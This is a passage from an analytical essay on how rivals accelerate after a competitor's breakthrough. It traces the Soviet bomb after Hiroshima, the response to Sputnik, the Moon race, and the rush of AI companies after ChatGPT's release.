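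The request of May 1945 is the best evidence that Hiroshima made a large difference. Germany was beaten and spies had described the American bomb in some detail, yet the men in charge of the Soviet project asked for 400 people. Three months later, after Hiroshima, they could have almost anything. The contrast is a little less sharp than it looks, because the request covered only the laboratory, and also in May the government set up a new enterprise to mine uranium in Central Asia. The project was growing before Hiroshima, but nothing in its growth suggests that a crash programme was weeks away.

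### How much doubt there was to remove

Stalin had been sceptical of the first reports about atomic bombs. According to Shamberg, he thought such a powerful weapon impossible and suspected that the reports were meant to draw Soviet resources away from the war. Kurchatov read the MAUD report in late 1942 and took it seriously. He told the government that excellent physicists had evidently written it and that a bomb was more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought, but he worried that some of the intelligence might have been fabricated to mislead Soviet science.

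On 8 August 1945, two days after Hiroshima, Stalin discussed the bomb with the American ambassador, Averell Harriman. According to the record in the Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*, he said that Soviet scientists found the problem very difficult and had tried to solve it without success. He also told Harriman that Britain had got nowhere with its research, although his own agents had been sending him British results since 1941. He was probably hiding what he knew, so the conversation is weak evidence of whether he had believed a bomb was possible before Hiroshima.

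Hiroshima showed that the Americans had not been wasting their money, and it also made the stolen information more credible. Soviet agents had described a plutonium bomb and roughly when the Americans would test it, and they had now proved right, so a hoax seemed less likely. For the Soviets, knowing that a bomb was feasible and having the leaked method therefore reinforced each other, and adding up a separate saving for each would miss part of the effect. The scientists at Sarov still did many experiments and calculations to check the American design before they agreed to use it.

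Doubts about Soviet ability to build a bomb continued after Hiroshima. When Kurchatov started the research reactor in December 1946, sixteen months after the bombing, Beria asked "Is that it?" and how he could be sure it was working. After the Soviet test in 1949, Beria drove to find a physicist who had watched an American test in the Pacific in 1946 and asked whether the two explosions looked alike. Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official on the project, recalled that the research reactor gave everyone confidence that they were on the right course.

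Hiroshima removed fairly little doubt among the Soviet physicists, because their own calculations and the intelligence already suggested that a bomb would work. It removed more doubt among the men who controlled the money. The news gave them proof that the bomb worked and frightened them on the same day, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of proof and fear on the decree of 20 August.

The history of the hydrogen bomb partly separates the effect of fear from the effect of proof that a weapon is feasible. In the summer of 1949 Soviet scientists recommended continuing work on a hydrogen bomb, but Beria set the matter aside. On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that the United States would build one. Nobody had yet built a hydrogen bomb, so the announcement was not proof that it could be done, but before the end of February Stalin had signed two decrees to speed up the Soviet effort. In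 the covering letter, as Holloway paraphrases it, Beria wrote that the weapon would be difficult and expensive but that the Soviet Union needed it because its enemy would have it. Fear alone was evidently enough to secure the money, though Beria also had more time for hydrogen bombs after the first Soviet atomic test.

### The Smyth Report

On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, released an official account of the work (Arms Control Wonk, *The Smyth Report*, 2011). The Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth wrote the account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*. In the preface, he called it a general account, "neither a documented official history nor a technical treatise for experts", and said that secrecy had led him to omit many interesting developments.

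A general account was still useful, because readers could learn from it which ways of making bomb material had worked, on what scale, and roughly what equipment each required. The Soviet government had a translation by the end of 1945, and in 1946 a Moscow publisher of railway books printed Smyth's *Atomnaya energiya dlya voennykh tselei* for general sale. The translators had read the original closely. The Russian edition contained, word for word, a sentence that the Americans had cut from their second edition. It described waste products that absorb neutrons and had nearly stopped the first American plutonium reactors. The American physicist Arnold Kramish found the sentence in the Russian edition in 1948.

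The report most clearly affected uranium enrichment. Shamberg writes that it led the Soviet project to choose gaseous diffusion as its main method. A diffusion plant turns uranium into a gas and pumps it through thousands of porous barriers, and the lighter isotope passes through each slightly more easily. The plant was still hard to build, because the barriers needed pores a few thousandths of a millimetre wide, about a million to the square centimetre. When the machinery kept failing, Beria gave the engineers three months to fix it and told them to "prepare rusks", meaning food for prison. They improved it, but it could still enrich uranium to only 75%, and a bomb needed 94%. The project had no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

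The enrichment method that the Soviet Union took from the Smyth Report contributed nothing to its first bomb, which used plutonium. Kurchatov had pointed to plutonium as a bomb material in March 1943, more than two years before the report appeared. By July 1943 he had also concluded from stolen documents that gaseous diffusion was the main American enrichment method. The report may have saved Soviet engineers some months on reactors, and it let them check what the spies had sent, but it is hard to find a large effect on the date of the first test.

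### What the spies supplied

In a memorandum of July 1943, Kurchatov analysed 237 stolen reports on the American work, including 29 on separating isotopes by gaseous diffusion, 29 on uranium-graphite reactors and 55 on the chemistry of uranium. The most valuable later source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist who had joined the British project and went to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, in 1944. He had offered his help to the Soviet embassy in London and refused payment.

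Fuchs warned the Soviet physicists about spontaneous fission in plutonium. Some plutonium atoms split without any outside trigger, and the stray neutrons can set off the chain reaction before the bomb is fully assembled. The physicists had no plutonium at that point, so they could not yet have discovered this by experiment. Fuchs also gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives squeeze a ball of the metal from all sides.

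Khariton said in 1992 that "our first atomic bomb was a replica of the American", according to a Russian newspaper quoted by Shamberg. He and Kurchatov had been under pressure to produce a bomb quickly, and a design that had already worked was the safest choice. Failure could have cost them their freedom or their lives. Holloway says the Soviet bomb was probably not an exact copy, since exact copies are more expensive to make. The Russian Presidential Library's *The first Soviet atom bomb was tested* describes it as structurally similar to "Fat Man", the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki.

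Participants and historians disagree about how much espionage mattered. Two retired intelligence officers, Pavel Sudoplatov and Leonid Kvasnikov, claimed after the Soviet collapse that the Soviet bombs were mainly the product of espionage. Khariton and a colleague, Yurii Smirnov, called the intelligence contribution outstanding but gave the main credit to Soviet science and industry. They endorsed a statement from Russia's foreign intelligence service that espionage had played "a subsidiary part". Shamberg reports an estimate, found in several publications, that using the American design saved a year. Holloway thinks that Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly, but he doesn't estimate the delay.

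### What set the pace

A test needs both a working design and enough plutonium. The plutonium was ready later, so it determined the date of the 1949 Soviet test. Engineers had already dropped the bomb from an aircraft without its plutonium to check that the other parts worked. The plutonium hemispheres were finished only about four weeks before the test, after two years in which the reactor and chemical plants had been late or out of order.

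Because the test also had to wait for plutonium, the year that the American design is supposed to have saved may not have brought the test forward by a full year. If the borrowed design was ready six months before the plutonium, a Soviet design that took a year longer would have delayed the test by only six months. If it was ready a full year before, the slower design would have caused no delay. Nobody has published the figures needed to settle this, but a year is probably the most that the extra design work would have delayed the test. Espionage may also have saved time on reactors and chemistry, where any saving would have brought the test forward by the same amount, but those contributions are harder to estimate. The Nuclear Museum makes the related point that the bomb had no single secret.

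The Soviet Union needed uranium to make plutonium, and in August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get the uranium they needed. They had a start because a Soviet team that included Khariton had been lucky enough to find about 100 tons of uranium compounds in Germany that spring. Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year on the research reactor. Neither Hiroshima nor any secret about the bomb contributed to the find.

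A large reactor needed much more uranium. According to Shamberg, only 0.01% of the uranium taken from the reactor came out as plutonium, or about 100 grams per ton. A Nagasaki-type bomb contains roughly six kilograms, so the plant had to process some 60 tons of irradiated uranium for each bomb. The Central Asian mines produced 66 tons of uranium in 1947 and 136 in 1948, while Eastern Europe supplied 209 and 447. About three-quarters of the supply in both years came from countries that the Soviet Union controlled or dominated, as the decree of 20 August had anticipated.

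*How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian of science Michael Gordin, argues that giving the bomb priority could shorten these stages. Stalin could send prisoners to build reactors, recruit hundreds of thousands of miners in occupied Germany, and take steel and engineers from the rest of a ruined economy. Shortages of uranium and industrial capacity did slow the Soviet project, as Groves expected, but he had not allowed for a ruler who would sacrifice everything else to overcome them.

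In September 1945 Groves estimated that the Soviet Union could solve the industrial problems in five years with a major effort, or in seven to ten at normal peacetime priority. This gives a rough value of between 1.4 and 2 for *k*, the rise in the rival's pace in the formula for the lead. The Soviet project took 49 months from Hiroshima to the test. If Groves's ratio was right and the explosion saved no work (*s* = 0), the same project at peacetime priority would have taken between 69 and 98 months, and the test would have come between the spring of 1951 and the autumn of 1953. On those assumptions, the extra effort brought the test forward by between 20 months and four years.

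That range is only a guide. Groves was badly wrong about how long the whole Soviet project would take, so his ratio may be wrong too. Reports from Stalin's spies might also have led him to give the bomb more than peacetime priority without Hiroshima, in which case the explosion had a smaller effect. But even the bottom of the range exceeds the year that the stolen design is usually thought to have saved, so the priority that followed Hiroshima probably mattered more than any document Fuchs handed over.

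### What the Americans expected

American officials worried about provoking the Soviet Union even before the United States had an atomic bomb. The Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, at OSTI, recounts that in 1944 Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science administrator, feared that an Anglo-American monopoly on the bomb might prompt the Soviets to "extraordinary efforts" of their own. He and James Conant, another senior science adviser, thought the Soviet Union could have a bomb in three or four years. The following April, Stimson (1945), the Secretary of War, wrote in *Memorandum discussed with the President* that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that the United States was practically certain to lose its monopoly eventually.

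Most later forecasts overestimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. Gordin collects those of Groves and three physicists from the American project: Leo Szilard (who had helped to start it), Hans Bethe, and Frederick Seitz. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the estimates of the Central Intelligence Agency and its immediate predecessor.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
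|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 1944 | 1947–48 |
| Groves | September 1945 | about 1955 |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–65, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953 most probable, mid-1950 at the earliest |
| *Actual test* | | *August 1949* |

Bush and Conant's estimate was a year or two too early, and the Franck committee's guess of three or four years was about right. The Soviet scientists had also been too optimistic. Kurchatov had first aimed for 1947, two years before the test that astonished Washington.

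The gap between a forecast such as 1953 and the actual date of the first Soviet bomb measures the forecasters' error, which could have several causes, and not the effect of Hiroshima. Forecasts made after August 1945 were for a rival that had already seen the bomb, so they don't estimate how long the Soviet Union would have taken without seeing it.

Secrecy was one reason forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were wrong. Gordin points out that the people with the most secret information tended to give the longest estimates. Groves knew, as outsiders did not, that the United States and its allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. Almost everyone thought the metal was rare, because few people had looked for it. Forecasters also used "five years" loosely, to mean either five years from 1945 or five years from whenever they were speaking.

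Steury blames the CIA's habit of projecting the American timetable onto the Soviet Union without allowing for espionage, published information, German scientists or the "incalculable advantage" of knowing for certain that a bomb would work. The analysts were also too sure of their figures for Soviet uranium. From late 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in East Germany, reported that his factory was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no plausible use except to make uranium metal, and the quantity implied an output of up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts noted that this was far more than the known Soviet ore could support, but they did not revise their estimate of the ore. On 24 August 1949, five days before the test, the CIA still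 gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

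## Sputnik and the American reaction

Eight years after its first atomic test, the Soviet Union surprised the American public again by putting the first artificial satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957. It was a polished metal ball of 84 kilograms that sent out a radio beep. This time the American government had expected the launch. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, told the National Security Council (1957) six days later that it was no surprise. In November 1956 the intelligence agencies had estimated that the Soviets would be able to launch a satellite at any time after November 1957, and the launch came a month before that.

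Sputnik, as the satellite became known, comes close to isolating the effect of a spur. American engineers already knew that a satellite was possible. Their government had announced plans for one in July 1955, and by October 1957 they had finished building the first and were working on three more. Sputnik also taught them very little about how to build their own. In the formula for the lead, *s* was close to zero, so any acceleration had to come from fear, pride and money. The launch gave English the phrase "Sputnik moment", which American commentators used again when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

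### How an American plan spurred the Soviet one

The United States made the first public move in this race on 29 July 1955, when President Eisenhower's press secretary announced that the country would launch small satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The historian Asif Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* describes the announcement's effect on Sergei Korolev, the engineer in charge of the R-7, the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Korolev had sent the government a detailed satellite proposal in May 1954 but had won permission only for a modest research project.

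A week after the American announcement, Korolev and two senior officials again proposed a Soviet satellite. Their note to Nikita Khrushchev and the prime minister, Nikolai Bulganin, began with the American press reports (Khrunichev, Riabikov and Korolev, 1955). The three men wrote that the Americans were planning a satellite of about 45 kilograms, while the R-7 could lift one of 1.5 to 2 tons. They estimated that the Soviet satellite would cost up to 250 million roubles, not counting the rocket. Three days later the Presidium of the CPSU Central Committee (1955), the Communist Party's ruling body, approved the idea.

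Siddiqi thinks reports in the Soviet media were one reason for the American announcement. Korolev then attached American newspaper stories about a Soviet satellite to his letter, as evidence that the Soviet Union needed one. Siddiqi has since called this "a circular argument" in an interview with Fordham News.

The announcement gave Korolev an argument and a deadline, even though the Americans had not yet launched anything to prove that a satellite was feasible. On 30 August 1955 he told the Soviet Academy of Sciences that he hoped to begin launches between April and July 1957, just before the Geophysical Year started.

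A false report then led Korolev to change which satellite he launched first. The Soviets had planned to start with Object D, a laboratory weighing more than a ton. By late 1956 it was badly behind schedule, and ground tests showed that the R-7's engines were too weak to lift it. In September 1956 the US Army had test-fired a Jupiter-C rocket from Cape Canaveral, and Korolev heard that the Americans had tried to launch a satellite and failed. In January 1957 he asked the government to let him launch two much simpler satellites before Object D, and he warned that the Americans would do whatever it took to be first. The government agreed in February.

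Object D did not reach orbit until 15 May 1958, by which time the United States had launched three satellites. If Korolev had waited for it, the Americans might well have been first. So a mistaken belief about a rival may have put the Soviet Union ahead, much as a false rumour put OpenAI ahead on Navier–Stokes. But the late instruments and weak engines were also pushing Korolev towards a lighter satellite, and Object D might have flown earlier if the small satellites had not taken up his engineers' time.

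Korolev remained nervous until the launch. He brought it forward by two days because American scientists were due to present a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" in Washington on 6 October, and he suspected they would announce a launch with it.

### What the rocket implied

The rocket that carried Sputnik was an R-7 missile with a few modifications. The R-7 had made its first successful long flight on 21 August, and the Soviet news agency announced it six days later. Few Americans noticed, and most of those who did dismissed the claim. Sputnik was much harder to dismiss, because anyone with the right radio could hear it pass overhead.

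Newspapers immediately linked Sputnik to Soviet missile capability. A *Baltimore News-Post* story of 5 October, reproduced by the National Council for the Social Studies, reported a consensus among scientists that a country able to put a satellite in space "can place an ICBM anywhere on earth". Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said there was no doubt that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon".

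Sputnik showed that the Soviets had a very powerful rocket. A working missile also needs to come down close to its target, with a warhead that survives the heat of re-entry, and Sputnik demonstrated neither. On 3 November the Soviets launched Sputnik 2, which carried a dog and weighed 508 kilograms. The test satellite that the United States tried to launch a month later weighed about 1.5 kilograms.

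### Why Eisenhower stayed calm

Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He conceded that it proved the power of Soviet rockets but pointed out that American long-range missiles already had top priority. The military was spending $5.2 billion a year on research and development, not counting weapons purchases.

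The American satellite project was separate from the missile program and much smaller. Scientists had presented it to Eisenhower as basic research and had first asked for $22 million. They asked for more as their plans grew, and the approved sum reached $110 million, but Eisenhower said that nobody had asked for any money to speed up the work.

He also knew far more than the public. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, describe how the CIA had kept him informed about Soviet missiles and warned him of Soviet plans to go into space. The public knew little about Soviet progress or how much the United States was developing.

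Eisenhower even had a reason to be pleased with Sputnik, because it removed a legal obstacle for the United States. He wanted satellites that could photograph the Soviet Union, but nobody had settled whether a country could lawfully send one over another's territory. Sputnik flew over almost every nation on earth and none protested. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower on 8 October that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States "a good turn", according to NASA's *One Small Ball in the Air*. Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite.

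At the National Security Council meeting on 10 October, Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, worried that American scientists would start racing to do everything before the Russians. Eisenhower told everyone who might have to face Congress or the press that the government had a good plan and would stick to it.

### From alarm to money

The plan lasted only a few weeks, and Eisenhower began adjusting it before he defended it. Three days after Sputnik 1, the Army's civilian head offered to launch a satellite and pointed out that there were eight surplus Jupiter-Cs. On 8 October, Eisenhower asked his defense secretary to have the Army prepare one for a satellite launch, but the order did not reach the Army's rocket centre in Alabama until 8 November, after Sputnik 2.

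In Congress, Lyndon Johnson was well placed to use the alarm politically. He led the Senate Democrats and chaired a subcommittee on military preparedness. McDougall's *Shooting the Moon* quotes an aide's memo advising Johnson that the issue, if properly handled, "would blast the Republicans out of the water" and make him president. One of his staff later said that Johnson began planning an inquiry on the night of the launch. Another aide, George Reedy, remembered a slower start, saying in the Space Settlement Institute's *George Reedy Interview* (1992) that he let the matter "vegetate" for about two weeks.

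The hearings opened on 25 November and kept missiles and satellites in the news for about six weeks. NASA's *60 years ago* (2017) counts 73 witnesses and more than 1,300 pages of testimony. The head of Vanguard, the Navy's satellite project, testified that it could have beaten Sputnik if it had been a higher priority. Quarles testified that the government had not accelerated any rocket programme since Sputnik because none needed it. Johnson mocked this as a promise that Americans could have adequate defence "and eat their cake too".

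On 6 December, the first complete Vanguard rocket rose about a yard from its launch pad, fell back and exploded. The failure was public and followed two Soviet successes. Republicans also wanted a satellite quickly, partly to limit spending. According to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Legislative Leadership Meeting* from January 1958, Senator William Knowland hoped that a successful launch would stop demands for money "from going hog wild". Eisenhower complained at the same meeting that the country had fallen behind "in a contest which we never considered a contest".

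The Army's Jupiter-C put Explorer 1 into orbit on 31 January 1958. The satellite carried a radiation detector that the physicist James Van Allen had built for Vanguard, whose readings led to the discovery of the Earth's radiation belts. Knowland had hoped this success would quiet the demands for money, but the demands continued, and supporters of a crash programme now wanted to send a probe to the Moon. Eisenhower told Republican leaders on 4 February that he would rather have a good Redstone, the Army's short-range missile, than hit the Moon, because "we didn't have any enemies on the moon!"

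By early 1958, officials in Washington were arguing about who should run the space programme. On 7 February the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which took charge of military space projects. Eisenhower's science advisers wanted a civilian agency for the rest, and in July he signed the law that created NASA. The same year, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about a billion dollars over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships, and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

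Several of these measures were older plans that Sputnik made easier to pass. Federal aid to education had failed in Congress for years amid disputes over segregation, church schools and federal control. Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, both Democrats from Alabama, had been working on student aid before the launch, and the word "defense" in the title made their bill hard to oppose. NASA grew out of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), which had run government aviation research for four decades. According to NASA, the new agency opened on 1 October 1958 with 8,240 staff, 8,000 of them from the NACA.

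The Army already had a rocket, the NACA had laboratories, and members of Congress had a bill. They had lacked a reason for the president or their colleagues to say yes, and the alarm over Sputnik supplied one. This probably explains why the response took only months, and a country with nothing ready would have responded more slowly to the same alarm.

### What the budgets show

The table gives spending in millions of dollars by American fiscal year, which then began on 1 July of the previous calendar year. Congress had settled most of the 1958 budget before Sputnik, so 1959 is the first full year that shows the launch's effect. The research figures for the Defense Department and for NASA (the NACA until 1958) come from *The Budget for Fiscal Year 1997, Historical Tables*. The figures for all space activities come from the *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* and begin in 1959.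 The last column gives total funding for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for research and science education at universities.

| Fiscal year | Defense Department research and development | NACA/NASA research and development | All government space activities | NSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 1,397 | 43 | – | 12.5 |
| 1957 | 1,882 | 55 | – | 38.6 |
| 1958 | 2,178 | 72 | – | 49.5 |
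| 1959 | 4,950 | 115 | 785 | 132.9 |
| 1960 | 5,517 | 330 | 1,066 | 158.6 |
| 1961 | 6,466 | 646 | 1,809 | 175.0 |
| 1962 | 6,689 | 1,112 | 3,295 | 260.8 |
| 1964 | 7,419 | 3,693 | 6,831 | 354.6 |
| 1966 | 6,675 | 5,275 | 6,971 | 466.0 |

Defense research appears to more than double between 1958 and 1959, but this jump, the most dramatic in the table, is also the least trustworthy. Much of it is probably a change in accounting. Eisenhower had already put military research and development at $5.2 billion a year in October 1957, while the table has only about $2.2 billion for that fiscal year, so the two figures must count different things. In January 1958 he described the sum set aside for research and development as a "very generous $5 billion", which was no increase over his October figure.

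The NSF's funding rose sharply after Sputnik, to about $132 million in 1959, but it had already tripled between 1955 and 1957. Growth slowed to 28% in 1958. At 28% again, funding would have reached about $63 million in 1959, which would make Sputnik responsible for the other $69 million, or roughly half the total. If funding had instead tripled again between 1957 and 1959, it would have reached about $119 million, only $13 million short of the actual figure. The 28% estimate seems more realistic, because agencies' budgets rarely keep tripling.

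Sputnik's clearest effect on government spending was the increase in money for space. The government had approved $110 million for its scientific satellites over several years, and in fiscal 1959 alone it put $785 million into space. Some of that went to reconnaissance satellites, which the Air Force had started before Sputnik, so Sputnik does not explain the whole increase.

Funding kept rising after the alarm over Sputnik faded. The National Science Foundation's *Reappraisal and Reorganization* (1959) reported that the "haste and urgency of late 1957 were far less apparent" a year later. The agency's funding still rose again in 1960, as it did in every other year shown in the table. Once an agency has staff, buildings and grant-holders, its supporters no longer need to cite a Soviet satellite to defend its budget.

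### How much sooner the satellite flew

The United States reached orbit 119 days after the Soviet Union. To estimate Sputnik's effect, we need to know when the United States would have done so without it. According to the Eisenhower Foundation's (1957) summary of the minutes of a Cabinet meeting two weeks after Sputnik's launch, the Vanguard team still planned to launch its main satellite the following March. Vanguard 1 reached orbit on 17 March 1958, 164 days after Sputnik.

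If Vanguard would have kept to that schedule without the shock, Sputnik brought the first American satellite forward by 45 days and cut the Soviet lead by a little over a quarter. The effect could be larger, because Eisenhower wanted both satellite projects to have the highest priority in early 1958, and Vanguard might have slipped without that priority. But the project was clearly close to success, and even with a delay of several months it would still have met Eisenhower's original deadline, the end of 1958.

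Harder work also accounted for little of the 45 days saved. The Jupiter-C of September 1956 was almost identical to the rocket that launched Explorer 1 and lacked only a working fourth stage, according to Invention & Technology's *How America Chose Not To Beat Sputnik Into Space*. Wernher von Braun, who led the Army's rocket engineers, had wanted to use such a rocket since 1955. Time's *Reach for the Stars* reports that he argued then, "We're way ahead on this," but a panel of scientists chose the untried Vanguard. Because of Sputnik, he was allowed to use what he already had. Quarles admitted at Johnson's hearings that the Army should have had the job in the first place.

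Sputnik's effect on American missile programmes is harder to find in the first months. The big programmes had been running at top priority since the mid-1950s, and Quarles's testimony suggests that the Pentagon saw nothing useful to add. The programmes had little room to speed up, at least until somebody decided to build far more missiles than planned.

### How frightened the public was

Historians disagree about the public mood. *Sputnik and the Origins of the Space Age*, by former NASA chief historian Roger Launius, maintains that "hysteria" is the only word for the mood on 5 October. An informal study by the US Information Agency less than two weeks after the launch also found near-hysteria in the United States and, according to NASA, concluded that it was increasing concern in friendly countries. If so, American alarm was making the Soviet success look bigger abroad.

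The historian Erik Conway takes the opposite view in Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007), where he argues that the American reaction resembled the Soviet one in important ways. Soviet leaders were unexcited by the launch. Khrushchev congratulated the engineers and went to bed, and *Pravda*'s editors did not make it the main headline until they saw the uproar in the West.

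The timing gives Conway some support. The furore took several days to build, while politicians and editors worked out what the satellite meant, and Reedy's two weeks of inaction would be odd in a panicking capital. But the Information Agency was writing at the time and had no obvious reason to exaggerate bad news for its own government. Perhaps the fear was real but needed prompting. The disagreement matters less for the budgets than it seems to, since Congress votes the money, and a senator who believes voters are frightened will act much as he would if they were.

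### The missile gap

The alarm lasted longer in arguments about missiles, where almost nobody could check the facts. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist who advised Eisenhower, thought the Soviets were probably about a year ahead on ICBMs, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. In a joint estimate of August 1958, the American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was capable of having 100 ICBMs in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Democrats spoke of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy used the issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

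In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of the Soviet missile force to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. The actual number is usually given as four.

Part of the mistake was to assume that the Soviet Union would build as many missiles as it could. It could perhaps have built 500, but the R-7 was a poor weapon. It needed a huge launch pad and hours of fuelling, so the Soviet leadership built only a few and waited for better designs. Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that missiles would soon put bombers in museums. In 1949 the secret Soviet atomic bomb project had succeeded four years earlier than the CIA expected, and after Sputnik the fear of repeating that error must have made high missile estimates easier to believe.

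Satellites did much to correct American overestimates of Soviet missile numbers. On 7 February 1958 two of Eisenhower's advisers, James Killian and Edwin Land, proposed a satellite that would photograph the ground and drop its film back to Earth in a capsule (Eisenhower Library, *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, 1958). The first successful capsule came down in August 1960, and within about a year the satellites had photographed enough of the Soviet Union to show how few missiles it had.

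By then the United States had committed itself to a large missile force. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the new administration expanded the programme anyway, and by 1967 the country had 1,054 ICBMs. The false estimates can't explain all of the increase, because inter-service rivalry and domestic politics also contributed to it. Still, Khrushchev had made a serious mistake by provoking his rival with an advantage he did not have.

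### Gagarin and the Moon

In early 1961 Kennedy had not yet committed to a space race. McDougall writes that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, opposed crash programmes and that Kennedy feared that an astronaut might die. In March he agreed only to speed up work on the Saturn, a large new rocket.

On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Five days later, CIA-backed Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, and Fidel Castro's forces defeated them within three days. On 20 April, in the *Memo from President Kennedy to Vice President Johnson*, Kennedy asked whether the United States could overtake the Soviet Union in space. On 25 May he asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade.

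Gagarin's flight did not speed up the first American astronaut by much, if at all. Alan Shepard made a short flight into space, though not into orbit, on 5 May 1961, 23 days after Gagarin, in a capsule that NASA had been developing since 1958. The effect on the Moon programme was much greater. NASA's total budget rose from $964 million in fiscal 1961 to $5.1 billion in 1964. It is impossible to say how much of this was due to Gagarin and how much to the failed invasion of Cuba, because Kennedy needed a success after both.

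Six days after Sputnik, Arthur Larson, an Eisenhower aide, suggested at the National Security Council that the United States plan to achieve one of the next breakthroughs first, such as a manned satellite or "getting to the moon". Eisenhower replied that the country couldn't try to outdo the Russians in every field of science. Kennedy faced a similar Soviet triumph and made the opposite choice. How a rival reacts to a display therefore depends a good deal on who is in charge, and the Soviet leaders who approved Sputnik in 1955 could not have known who that would be.

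The Moon landing is the strongest evidence that Soviet successes greatly accelerated the American space program. Without them, Congress probably would not have paid for a landing by 1969. When Apollo 11 landed that year, the Soviet Union was losing a race it would soon abandon. But the United States was no longer trying to match what the Soviets had done, because Kennedy had picked a goal so far beyond both countries' rockets that the Soviet head start would matter little.

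## ChatGPT and the rush of rival AI companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a large language model, a program that learns to write by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. It was free and open to anyone, and more than a million people tried it within a week. By the end of February 2023, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and Meta had all announced responses. Much of what they announced had existed before ChatGPT's release, just as American engineers had a satellite nearly ready when Sputnik flew.

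### What the rivals already had

ChatGPT's basic design is the transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. OpenAI had sold access to an earlier model, GPT-3, since 2020, so any company could pay to find out what such a model could do. Others were soon training models at that scale. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), a count for the research group Epoch AI, lists 21 models released in 2022 that each took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. One was Meta's OPT-175B, which anyone could download from May 2022.

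Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA, which one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, had come to believe was sentient. The public had been able to try a limited version in an app since August 2022. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* reports Lemoine's claim that Google had planned a full release by the end of the year. Meta had released the chatbot BlenderBot in August. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that people found it boring "because it was made safe". In November Meta released Galactica, a model for summarising science, but withdrew it after three days because critics found its summaries inaccurate and sometimes biased.

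Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said in January 2023 that the technology behind ChatGPT wasn't necessarily better than what Google and Meta had developed. A year after the launch, Axios' *How ChatGPT rewired the tech world* judged that Google's internal progress had matched or exceeded OpenAI's. Riedl thought OpenAI's real advantage was that it had been releasing its models for two years and using people's ratings of their answers to improve them. ChatGPT itself was largely existing work, since OpenAI had finished training the underlying model in early 2022.

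Rival engineers therefore learned little from the launch about whether they could build a chatbot, but it did show that a company could release an error-prone one to the public and keep it available. Microsoft had tried in 2016 with Tay and took it down in less than a day, after users got it to praise Hitler. ChatGPT made things up, but people kept using it. Google's managers could reasonably doubt that the public would be as patient with them. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said in October 2025 that Google's chatbot had not yet reached the point where "people would have been okay with Google putting out that product", according to NDTV.

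### Why demand was news

In December 2022, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, replied that ChatGPT "really strikes a need that people seem to have", according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2022). Dean and Pichai said that Google had similar capabilities but that a mistake would hurt it more, because people need to be able to trust its answers. Gizmodo reports that at that point Google didn't plan to rush its models out.

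Proof of demand can overturn such a decision by raising the expected gain from an early release and by creating a loss from waiting. Suppose a company has a working chatbot that it hasn't released. It expects an early release to gain it 4 from new users and lose it 10 from embarrassments, so it waits. Then a rival's chatbot attracts many users. The company doubles its estimate of what the users are worth, to 8, but an early release would still lose it 2 overall. However, some of its existing customers will now leave for the rival unless it offers a chatbot too. If waiting would lose it 5, the company does better to release early and lose 2, though it would have been better off if nobody had launched a chatbot.

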